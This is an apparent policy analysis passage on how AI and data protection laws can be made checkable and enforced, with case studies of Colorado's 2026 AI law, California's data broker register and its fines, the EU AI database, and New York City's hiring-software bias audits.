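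Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes. Its remaining duties, which apply from 1 January 2027, are mostly to inform people. A deployer must give notice before it uses automated technology to "materially influence" an important decision, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's part in it. Developers and deployers must keep, for at least three years, the records needed to demonstrate compliance.

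The duty to send a description within 30 days does well on the drafting test. It sets a deadline, makes one entity responsible, and applies to each person refused, who will notice if no letter comes. Other parts of the law still use open-ended standards. Developers must tell deployers about important updates "within a reasonable time", and a person can ask for human review of the decision only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

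The hardest term to check is "materially influence", on which the whole law depends. An employer can claim that the recruiter looked at the software's score and then decided for herself, and an authority can hardly prove otherwise. California's rules on automated decisions, which also apply from January 2027, have a worse version of the same problem. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can therefore avoid them by appointing a reviewer who understands the output, considers it with other information and has the authority to change the result. It is difficult for an outsider to tell whether the reviewer really does this. New York City's law on hiring software also left employers considerable room to conclude that it did not cover them.

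Colorado's attorney general dealt with this by reversing the burden of proof. Under the rules he adopted in November 2026, quoted in Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), a rank or score is presumed to have influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence about what else the recruiter considered, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to disagree.

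*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to an earlier draft that applied the presumption when the output was "consistent with the outcome". It argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would fall under the presumption every time. The logic is right, but such an employer would only have to send the rejected applicant a letter or keep a note of how the reviewer decided. The larger risk is probably that employers start producing identical notes for every decision.

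Crenshaw also objects to a draft rule that deployers must identify their data sources by name, and would prefer categories such as "public records". Tracing every source through several vendors could be expensive, but an official can check the name of a data broker against a contract. A category as broad as "public records" gives the official little to check, because it is almost impossible to get wrong. Consumer groups led by EPIC, a privacy organisation, pressed for stronger rules in the same consultation.

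Colorado's attorney general still has to sue to obtain a penalty, so better wording does not make the state's law enforceable without lawsuits. Until 2030, if he thinks the breach can be corrected and the firm did not act knowingly or repeatedly, he must also give the firm 60 days to do so and avoid the penalty. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. This focus is understandable for a new law, but it loses much of the benefit of the 30-day deadline, because intent is one of the most expensive things to prove.

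### Four AI duties compared

The table applies the test to the EU duty to register high-risk systems, California's duty to build hidden labels into AI-generated content, the risk management programme in Colorado's 2024 law, and the 30-day explanation in its replacement.

| | Registration | Labelling | Risk management | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible from outside or in one document?** | Yes, in the database | Yes, by generating an image and checking it | Only whether a programme exists | Yes, in the letter |
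| **Date?** | Before the system goes on sale | When the tool generates the content | None for the programme's quality | 30 days after the decision |
| **One responsible entity?** | The provider | The company offering the tool | The deployer | The deployer |
| **Countable unit?** | The system | The image, or the day | No obvious one | The person refused |
| **Firm produces the proof?** | Yes, by registering | No, but the authority can test the tool itself | Partly | Yes, from its records |
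| **Silence a breach?** | Yes | Yes, if a missing label counts as silence | Not once a document exists | Yes |

Labelling is easy to check at the source. An official can generate a hundred images with a company's tool and look for the mark in each, without the company's help. An unmarked image found online is much weaker evidence of a breach, because a user may have removed the mark by taking a screenshot or made the image with a different tool. A drafter who wants cheap enforcement should therefore apply the duty to the tool's output, not to images found online.

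A duty to register meets nearly all the criteria for being easy to check, but a regulator cannot tell from the database who has failed to register. For risk management, a yearly filing deadline would let a regulator establish that a programme is missing from the lack of a filing alone, but it would do nothing about inadequate programmes.

### The case against precise rules

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A speed limit of 90 km/h is a rule because the legislature decides in advance what is too fast, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because a judge decides afterwards. Rules cost more to write because someone has to study the problem first, but they cost less each time an official applies them or a firm needs to know where it stands. Rules are therefore cheaper overall when the same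 situation arises often.

Suppose a rule specifying exactly what an explanation must contain costs €500,000 to write, and a general duty to explain costs €50,000. If deciding a case costs €200 under the rule and €5,000 under the general duty, the rule becomes cheaper overall at the 94th case. Employers reject applicants by the thousand, so a rule on explanations should easily pay for itself. A rule for models that only a few companies can build might never reach 94 cases. Technical change in AI also shortens a rule's useful life. If the rule has to be rewritten every two years, the 94 cases have to arise within that time.

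Kaplow's argument is about cost and assumes that the rule captures roughly what the legislature wanted. Firms have an incentive to look for cases where it doesn't. US accounting rules once let a company keep a partnership off its balance sheet if outside investors supplied at least 3% of the capital, and Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, designed partnerships around that figure to hide debt. An employer could game an explanation duty in a similar way by sending every rejected applicant the same vague letter on the 29th day.

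Drafters can rule out the most obvious evasions. Under Regulation B, the US rule on credit refusals, a lender cannot meet its duty to give reasons by citing its internal standards or policies. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) similarly would add detail to the new law, which requires only a "description", by making deployers disclose the principal reasons for the outcome. But each addition makes the rule longer and gives firms new wording to work around.

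The nursing home research is a more surprising objection, because consistency is supposed to be a strength of rules. In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), John and Valerie Braithwaite compared American inspectors, who applied hundreds of detailed rules, with Australian inspectors, who applied 31 broad standards, such as whether a home provided a homelike environment. The Australian ratings were more consistent, even though people would seem more likely to disagree about what is homelike than about a precise requirement.

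The Braithwaites explain this partly by the number of rules. Nobody can check hundreds of them in one visit, so inspectors focus on different ones and reach different judgments about the same home. The Australian inspectors could keep all 31 standards in mind, and they discussed what they saw with staff and residents before settling on a rating.

The study compared two national systems that differed in much besides their rules, and inspectors who agree can still be wrong. The Australian method also depends on trained people spending time on the premises. An inspector can notice within an hour that residents look neglected, but walking round an office won't show that a ranking model disadvantages older applicants. I think the finding counts more against long lists of rules than against precise ones, because a law with five checkable duties gives an inspector little to choose between.

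### A broad duty with records behind it

Many laws combine the two. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", which is about as vague as Colorado's reasonable care. But in a prosecution the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Separate regulations also require employers with five or more staff to write down the main findings of their risk assessments. The GDPR likewise makes companies responsible for demonstrating that they follow its principles.

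For hiring software, the broad duty would forbid discrimination, and the required records would be the yearly table, the justification for any large gap and the underlying data. The authority first checks whether the filings arrived, which software can do for every employer at once. It reads them only when the figures look odd, complaints accumulate, or it draws the employer's name at random. If it then accuses the employer of breaking the broad duty, missing or incomplete records count against the employer. The broad duty still applies to a firm that games the table, and the authority can penalise a missing table even if it cannot afford to litigate the broad duty.

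The arrangement fails if nobody reads the records. Colorado's legislature funded its new law on the assumption that the attorney general's office would need an additional 0.4 of a post, or roughly 700 working hours, at a cost of $46,190 for the year. If the law had kept impact assessments, and each had taken two days to read and question properly, the new official could have dealt with fewer than 50 a year while doing nothing else. Firms soon learn when their filings go unread and start to copy last year's. Under the presumption in the 2024 law, copied paperwork might have protected them. Asking for figures in a fixed format helps because software can compare them across firms, but it only works for things that firms can count.

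The right against self-incrimination limits how far a law can penalise silence. In *Orkem* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission could require a company to supply documents and facts in a competition case, but could not make it admit the infringement. Individuals have stronger protection. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the same court held that a person under investigation for insider dealing could refuse to give answers that might expose him to punitive sanctions. A company's duty to file test results is therefore much less open to legal challenge than a sole trader's duty to explain what went wrong.

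A legislature can also drop the broad duty but still require records, as Colorado more or less did. From January 2027, an employer there can send every rejected applicant an accurate letter within 30 days, keep all the required records, and still use software that ranks women lower, without breaking the new law. State anti-discrimination law still applies, and the new law sets out how to divide fault between developer and deployer. But no one has to test the software for bias any more, so an applicant who suspects it will probably have to find the evidence herself and sue.

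## Finding out who is covered: registers and filing duties

An authority can easily prove that a filing is missing, but only if it knows that the firm had to file. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software but has no list of the employers that use such software. When an employer publishes nothing, neither the public nor the city can tell whether it is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap "null compliance". A register closes the gap by making a covered firm's absence from the list a breach in itself.

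The most useful recent example is California's Delete Act of 2023, which requires data brokers to register. It is not an AI law, but it deals with a problem that AI laws share, which is that people can't complain about a company they have never heard of.

### From the deadline to the fine

California law defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of consumers with whom it has no direct relationship. The state's attorney general kept the register of data brokers from 2020 to 2023, and the California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy, took it over in 2024.

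Any business that acted as a data broker in one year must register by 31 January of the next. It pays an annual fee, which was $6,000 for 2026, and reports what data it collected and who received it. For example, it must state whether it held data on immigration status or reproductive health, and whether it sold data to law enforcement, foreign actors or developers of generative AI. CalPrivacy then publishes the answers.

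Next, the agency has to find the firms that should have registered but haven't. It can compare this year's list with last year's, with the registers of Oregon, Texas and Vermont, with companies' own advertising, and with reports from the public. The agency, then abbreviated CPPA, announced a sweep for unregistered brokers in October 2024, and a year later it set up a "strike force" for the industry. When it finds a firm that is likely to be missing from the list, it writes to the firm to ask for information.

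The order in CalPrivacy's *In the Matter of S&P Global Inc* (2025) shows what follows. S&P Global, the financial data company, meant to register for its activities in 2024 and believed that it had, but nobody had completed the process. When CalPrivacy's investigators contacted the company, it found the mistake and promptly registered. By then it had been off the list from 1 February to 10 December 2025, which is 313 days, and the law sets the fine at $200 a day:

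313 × $200 = $62,600

CalPrivacy's board adopted the settlement on 30 December, twenty days after the breach ended. S&P Global admitted the facts, gave up its rights to a hearing and an appeal, and agreed to write procedures for registering on time. A court would get involved only if the company failed to pay or broke another term.

The fine runs from the deadline rather than from the agency's letter, so a broker can't stay off the list for free until somebody notices. Because the rate is fixed, nobody has to argue about how serious the breach was or how much the firm can afford, but S&P Global pays the same rate as a company with three employees. A full year's absence costs $73,000, about twelve times the fee, which would matter to a small broker but not to S&P Global.

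### Seventeen cases

By 17 November 2026 the agency had brought 17 enforcement actions against data brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). The table lists ten of the firms, based on the agency's decisions and announcements and on summaries by the law firms Barnes & Thornburg (*California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live*, 2026), Orrick (*CPPA fines data broker for failing to register under the Delete Act*, 2025) and Frankfurt Kurnit (2026). The last column shows each fine divided by $200.

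| Firm | Breach | Registration fine | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | Did not complete its registration | $62,600 | 313 |
| Accurate Append | Registered only after the investigation began | $55,400 | 277 |
| Cybba | Missed the 2025 deadline | $52,400 | 262 |
| National Public Data | Did not register or pay the fee | $46,000 | 230 |
| Datamasters | Did not register | $45,000 | 225 |
| SalesIntel | Missed the 2025 deadline | $36,400 | 182 |
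| LocateSmarter | Missed the 2026 deadline | $30,600 | 153 |
| WINR Data | Gave a wrong answer on a form filed on time | $12,200 | 61 |
| Clarivate | The same | $10,800 | 54 |
| Decision Resources | The same | $10,800 | 54 |

These firms were missing from the register for different reasons. S&P Global made a clerical error. ROR Partners, a marketing firm that paid $56,600 in fines and overdue fees, built audience lists for advertisers and may not have thought of itself as a data broker. Barnes & Thornburg points out that the legal test applies to each flow of data separately, so a company with its own customers can still be a broker for other data it resells. Datamasters sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease and drug addiction, and had more reason than most to avoid attention. A regulator following the enforcement pyramid would treat the three differently. The Delete Act sets the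 same fine of $200 a day for all of them, and CalPrivacy adds terms in the settlement, such as Datamasters' agreement to stop selling Californians' data.

Registration cases can also uncover other breaches. Anyone who wanted LocateSmarter to stop selling their data first had to supply part of their Social Security number, namely its final four digits. CalPrivacy fined it $79,890 for this under the state's general privacy law, on top of the registration fine and the unpaid fee.

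### Wrong answers

A register is useful only if its entries are accurate. On 31 January 2026, Clarivate and its affiliate Decision Resources both wrongly answered "yes" when the registration form asked whether they had sold data to a "foreign actor", which means the governments and companies of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Clarivate told the agency, CalPrivacy, in late March that it had overlooked the definition. CalPrivacy reasons in *In the Matter of Clarivate Analytics (US) LLC and DR/Decision Resources LLC* (2026) that a broker has to register "as required" by the law, so a false entry counts as a failure to register.

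The 54 days match the period from 1 February to 26 March, the day Clarivate first made contact. The entries stayed wrong until the board's order of 24 June. Counting to that date would have given 144 days and a fine of $28,800 each. The agency seems to have stopped counting when the company admitted the errors, although this isn't stated in the order.

CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), an advisory published in September, warns all brokers that they owe $200 for each day incorrect information appears in the register, whether the error is an honest mistake or a deliberate lie. Breaches are easier to prove because the agency doesn't have to investigate intent, but a broker that discovers its own error has a reason not to report it. A broker that reports on the 54th day pays $10,800 for certain. If it says nothing until the end of the year, the fine can reach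 $66,800, so a broker that cares only about money will report the error only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above about 16%.

That chance is probably lower for the errors that matter most. Clarivate, Decision Resources and WINR Data each reported a foreign sale that had not happened, then corrected themselves. A broker that really sells to a foreign government and answers "no" has no reason to come forward, and its entry looks the same as an honest one. CalPrivacy asks the public to report false entries, but outsiders rarely see a broker's customer list.

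California's rules make it needlessly hard for a broker to correct its register entry. After the deadline a broker can change only its contact details and web addresses, so the agency had to treat Clarivate's correction as a removal from the register followed by a backdated new registration. A better design would let a firm correct its entry without a fine for the first few weeks and keep a public log of the changes.

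### Estimating who is missing

An authority cannot tell from its own register how many companies are missing from it. *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*, by the campaign groups Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, combined four states' data broker registers in April 2025. It found 750 broker groups, of which 291 had not registered in California.

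Some of the 291 had lawful reasons for not registering in California. A broker that sells only Texans' data doesn't have to, and a company may have left the business since it registered elsewhere. The states exempt different firms, too. California excludes businesses covered by certain federal financial privacy laws, but Vermont doesn't, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025) explained in a letter to California's regulators. The comparison also misses every broker that has registered nowhere, and these probably include the worst. California's initial estimate of about 1,000 registrations is no more reliable. A spokesperson later described it to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, as a "rough estimate".

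The register has grown since then. It held 459 brokers in spring 2025 and more than 575 by February 2026, according to PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* (2026), and more than 600 in August, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026). Enforcement probably explains part of the increase, though nobody has separated its effect from the effects of publicity or new firms entering the business.

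The fines alone would not persuade a calculating firm to register. A broker that stays away for a year to save the $6,000 fee risks a $73,000 fine, so the condition *p* × *F* > *G* holds only if the chance of detection is above 8%. Dividing the 17 cases in about two years by the 291 possible absentees gives a rate of roughly 3% a year. The true rate could be higher, because some of the 291 owe nothing, or lower, because there are brokers that no state has found. Most of the firms that registered were presumably in the large middle group of Bowles's estimate, which obeys as long as it sees others being punished.

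The growth also pays for itself, because the fee funds the register. The 140 extra brokers pay $6,000 each, or $840,000 a year, while all the fines in the table total $362,200.

### Attaching a second duty to the list

An authority can also use its list to put other duties into effect. The Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP), which CalPrivacy launched in January 2026, lets a Californian send one free request asking every registered data broker to delete her data. Before that, she would have had to find and write to several hundred companies.

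The platform gives brokers scrambled versions of the identifiers people have submitted, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Brokers put their own records into the same format, scramble them in the same way and look for matches. They must then delete everything they hold on the people they find, including inferences about them, unless an exemption applies. They must also report on each request through the platform. Since 1 August 2026 brokers have had to go through this process at least once every 45 days. They must also delete any data on those people that they acquire later.

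More than 500,000 Californians had signed up by 25 August, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). White reports in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* that 30% of registered brokers began processing requests in the first week. This figure is early, because the first 45-day period ran until mid-September.

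The fine for ignoring DROP is $200 per request per day. Barnes & Thornburg works through the case of a broker that holds data on 5,000 of the people who signed up and ignores them for one 45-day period:

5,000 × 45 × $200 = $45 million

The firm notes that the formula has no fixed cap. A fine of $45 million would bankrupt many brokers, which raises the problem Ayres and Braithwaite describe, that some sanctions are too drastic to use. CalPrivacy can settle for less, as it did under the general privacy law with a clothing retailer that could not pay. But the size of the fine then depends on negotiation, which the flat daily rate for registration avoids.

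DROP also changes the incentives to register. A broker that registers must now build deletion software and delete the records of half a million people, so staying off the list saves much more than the $6,000 fee. But the law puts the deletion duty on data brokers in general, and Barnes & Thornburg sees an "obvious risk" for companies that should have registered and did not. If the agency can count every ignored request against an unregistered broker, not registering is far riskier than registering. Drafters who attach a duty to a register should state that the duty also binds companies that fail to register.

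Companies can also register one business and leave another off. Gueorguieva and colleagues found brokers with nearly identical privacy policies that did not mention one another, and recommend that the register show which companies own which.

### Registers that cover almost everyone

California's list is short enough for an official to read every entry. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive imposed a much broader duty. An organisation had to notify the national authority before it began processing personal data by computer, describing the purpose, the kinds of data and the recipients. Member states could grant exemptions, but the duty still covered a very large number of ordinary businesses.

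In 2018 the GDPR abolished the general duty to notify data protection authorities of personal data processing. According to its preamble, the duty imposed administrative and financial burdens and did not always improve data protection. Organisations now keep their own records of processing, show them to the authority on request, and assess the risks of the more dangerous uses in advance. The notifications had given authorities a little information about everybody, and an authority with a few dozen staff could do almost nothing with so many filings.

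Britain dropped the descriptions but kept the list, mainly to fund its regulator. Most organisations that decide how to use personal data (data controllers, in law) have to pay the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) an annual fee, and the ICO publishes a register of those that have paid. According to the ICO's *Financial Report* (2026), the fee raised £98.0 million in 2025/26, nearly nine-tenths of the office's income, up from £73.8 million the year before. Most of the increase came from raising the fee by about 30%.

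The ICO estimates that the UK has up to 3.3 million data controllers. The lowest fee is £52, or £47 by direct debit, so no more than about 2.1 million organisations can have paid in 2025/26. The real number must be lower because large companies pay up to £3,763. If the estimate is right, well over a million controllers are not on the register. Many of them are exempt, for example because they use personal data only for payroll and accounts, but nobody can tell how many.

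Finding unregistered organisations is worthwhile even when each owes only £52. The ICO attributes £2.7 million of its fee income to campaigns to identify organisations that should register and pay on time, which equals the lowest fee from about 52,000 of them. It can compare its register with the public records of Companies House, which list every British company. But the ICO's register contains little beyond names, addresses and fee levels, so an official could not use it to find firms that use AI to rank job applicants.

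### The AI Act's database

The EU has returned to registration for AI, but it covers a much narrower group. When the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin in December 2027, providers will have to register themselves and each system in an EU database before selling it. Public authorities will also have to register their use of such systems, and may not use one that its provider has not registered. A town council buying software to assess benefit claims will therefore have to check the register, which the regulator would otherwise have to do. The public will be able to read most entries, but not those on policing, migration and border control.

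The most contested registration duty covers systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. A provider whose product falls within a listed area, such as hiring, can decide that it is not high-risk because it performs only a minor or preparatory task. The European Commission proposed ending registration for these systems. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, reports that the proposal did not survive the negotiations over the 2026 amendments, although legislators simplified the information providers must supply. Providers must also document their reasoning before putting the system on the market and show it to authorities on request.

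Without this duty, a provider could avoid the strict rules by writing a memo that nobody outside the company knew existed. Because exempt systems must be registered, an authority can list every hiring product that claims the exemption and ask for the memos. Sometimes it may not need them. The Act treats any system in the listed areas that profiles people as high-risk, so an authority could spot a contradiction if a vendor registers its software as exempt but advertises on its website that it scores each applicant's personality.

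Three features of California's register are missing from the EU's. EU providers pay no fee, so the database doesn't fund the officials who are supposed to check it. The Act sets maximum fines and leaves the authority to work out the amount in each case, whereas California charges a daily rate. National legislators have some freedom over penalties and could probably add one. The third gap is the hardest to fill, since no authority has a list of AI providers to compare with the database. An authority could build one cheaply for a single sector. For example, it could ask fifty large employers which hiring software they use and look up each product in the database. Any missing product would belong either to a provider that had failed to register or to one that would need to explain why the product wasn't listed.

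The database also leaves out most users. A private lender that buys scoring software does not have to register, so the entry names only the seller. In a case like Hamburg's, the authority would learn that the product existed but would still have to ask who had bought it.

### China's filing number

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require a provider to file within ten working days of launching a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The provider submits the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a description to be published. If the filing is complete, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issues a number that the provider must display prominently on its website or app.

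The displayed number is worth copying because a user, a competitor or an app store can notice that it is missing without searching a database. The scope of the duty is less suitable for other countries because it depends on influence over public opinion, which reflects the government's interest in controlling content. Credit-scoring software that a bank uses internally would probably fall outside it. The published descriptions are also brief, and the regulator does not publish the self-assessments.

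### Governments' own systems

Public bodies use AI to make some of the most consequential decisions, and several governments require them to list their systems, but these inventories tend to have large gaps. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a follow-up audit by the state comptroller, which found that New York City still lacks a complete inventory. City agencies report their own tools, and the comptroller had already criticised the city's approach to AI as "ad hoc" in 2023. The city replies that its annual report in March 2026 documented a record number of tools. Without an outside list to compare against, the city can't tell whether more entries reflect better reporting or more use of AI.

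Other governments have had similar trouble. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 uses of AI, and that 15 of the 20 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data. The British government told its departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025.

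A daily fine makes little sense when a government agency fails to file, because it moves money from one part of the government to another. It would probably work better for the finance department to refuse to pay invoices for AI software until the contract carries a register number, since the vendor would then press the agency to file. The finance records would also supply the missing list to check the register against, though they would not cover tools that staff build themselves or use for free.

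### What an entry leaves out

California also has the best evidence on how much a register reveals about the firms on it. Gueorguieva and colleagues checked the websites of all 522 brokers registered in 2025, each of which had to publish figures on how many deletion and other privacy requests it received. After the July deadline, only 9% had published everything the law required, and 45% had published nothing. In a sample of 250, weighted to represent the whole list, 43% gave people no way to exercise at least one of their legal rights.

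These firms obeyed the duty to register. Failing to register carries a fine of $200 a day, while failing to publish the figures carries no fine. The difference in penalties is probably not the only reason for the gap in compliance, since registering takes less work than tracking requests, but it suggests that firms that register won't necessarily comply with duties that carry no fine. CalPrivacy has started to address this through settlements that require Cybba and SalesIntel to publish the figures.

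A form's design can also hide a breach. When brokers left a figure blank in the 2025 register, the agency's system recorded a zero, so nobody could tell a broker that had received no requests from one that had not answered. A form should reject blank fields or record them as blank.

van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, went further and sent a request for access to personal data to all 543 brokers then on the list. They found "rampant non-compliance". Some of the brokers that did reply asked for personal details that they had not previously held, so a person trying to find out what a broker knew about her had to tell it more.

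Both studies depended on the register to identify which brokers to test, but the researchers learned how the brokers behaved only by visiting the websites and sending the requests. Learning how AI systems behave will also require testing them. An entry in the EU database can show that a product scores loan applicants, who sells it and in which countries, but not whether its scores are fair.

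## Checking what firms do: audits, inspections and automated sweeps

A firm can hire an auditor to test its AI system, or the authority can send its own inspectors or test the product from outside, as any customer could. Legislators often prefer audits because the firm pays for them and the authority needs fewer staff.

How much an audit reveals depends on who picks the auditor, who pays, what criteria the auditor applies, who sees the report and who re-checks the work. New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, is the best-documented AI audit requirement, and it left most of these choices to employers.

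### New York City's bias audits

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules, postponed the start twice and began enforcement in July 2023. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that score, classify or rank people applying for a job or a promotion.

An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

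The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest rate. Suppose a tool shortlists 280 of 1,000 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 124 | 31.0% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 56 | 28.0% | 0.90 |
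| White women | 250 | 68 | 27.2% | 0.88 |
| Black women | 150 | 32 | 21.3% | 0.69 |

The tool selects 30% of men and 25% of women, so the ratio for women is 0.83. The ratio for Black applicants as a whole is 0.85. Both ratios are above the federal threshold of 0.8, and only the figures that combine sex and race show how badly Black women do, so the city requires auditors to report those too. Auditors can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios based on a handful of people are unreliable. If 15 of the 1,000 applicants had been Native American, the auditor could have left them out.

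Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer whose tool scores 0.69 for Black women complies by publishing the figure. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with bad results, and employers would then look for fairer software.

### How employers ruled themselves out

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override conclusions reached in other ways. If an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and references 25%, the law covers the software. If the employer instead gives the interview 40% and the score 35%, the law no longer applies, although the software and its scores are the same.

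Employers make this decision themselves and don't have to report it to anyone. The effects were visible within months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), which coined that term for the gap, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each search. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

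Null compliance means these numbers can't show how many of the other employers broke the law. The researchers emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not cover them. The replies also turned up two audit reports that the students had missed. One employer said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York.

Very few of the published audits reported bad results, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, but the figures are what one would expect if they were.

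Employers with bad audit results have a good reason to hide them, because publishing gives federal regulators and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. If publishing would add $50,000 to an employer's expected costs from discrimination claims, hiding the audit saves money unless the chance of receiving the maximum penalty is above about 9%. It is also unclear whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant, so an employer can't easily estimate the penalty it risks.

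The researchers recommend covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. They also suggest putting all the audits in one public repository. This scope avoids the difficulty with Colorado's phrase "materially influence", because an official can see what the software produces from a demonstration alone.

### What the state found when it checked again

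In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcing the law. DCWP had acted mainly on complaints from affected people. It received two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026).

The comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's helpline. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the consultants Timko and Schmidt, describes one caller who was told to take her complaint to the employer it was about.

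Misrouting probably explains only part of the shortage. If real callers were misrouted as often as the test callers, two complaints received would mean about eight attempted in two years, still very few for a city of more than eight million people. The larger problem is that a rejected applicant rarely knows whether software ranked her, and can't find out how much weight the employer gave the ranking.

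DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data used and how employers posted the results. Several of the 17 may concern the same company, and nobody has ruled on them. Both checks covered only employers that had published audits, drawn from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the problems turned up among employers that were at least trying to comply.

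DCWP had a written procedure for these reviews, called the Enforcement Workbook, and could ask the city's technology office for expert help, but it used neither. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had told the City Council in June that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described its approach as "education-first".

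In reply to the comptroller, DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and accepted one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt report that the agency saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. The resource problem is real, but the agency was unlikely to find much evidence of breaches without looking for them.

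The law's wording may have contributed to this passivity. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. A clause expressly letting the agency demand records from any employer in the city would have settled the question.

The agency has changed since then. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the first ten months of a new commissioner, Sam Levine. He previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the agency's budget and staff, and it now has a research and analytics division. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, pricing algorithms and chatbots. Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing the city's existing laws,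 according to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October 2026 article in The Chief, a newspaper for city workers.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees, and a bill introduced in May would create a city AI office with an online complaint portal. The portal would fix the misrouted calls, but it would not inform applicants that software had ranked them.

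Other legislatures have been slow to copy the audit duty. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, builds on laws such as New York's but requires notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits. The law lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This partly reverses New York's incentive, because an employer that tests its software and fixes the problems has a better defence. But employers can still choose not to test.

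### Changing who hires the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome of the audit. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who reports unfavorable ratios may not get next year's contract.

The strongest evidence on this conflict of interest again comes from Gujarat, where the economists who doubled factory inspections also ran an experiment on private auditors. The state already required certain plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, first checked whether the reports were true by sending independent engineers to take the same measurements shortly after the auditors left. Under the normal system, auditors reported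 that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% did.

The researchers then randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a different system, which ran for two years. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so that the plant could not choose its own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly. Engineers re-measured a random sample of the readings, and in the second year auditors whose figures matched the engineers' earned more.

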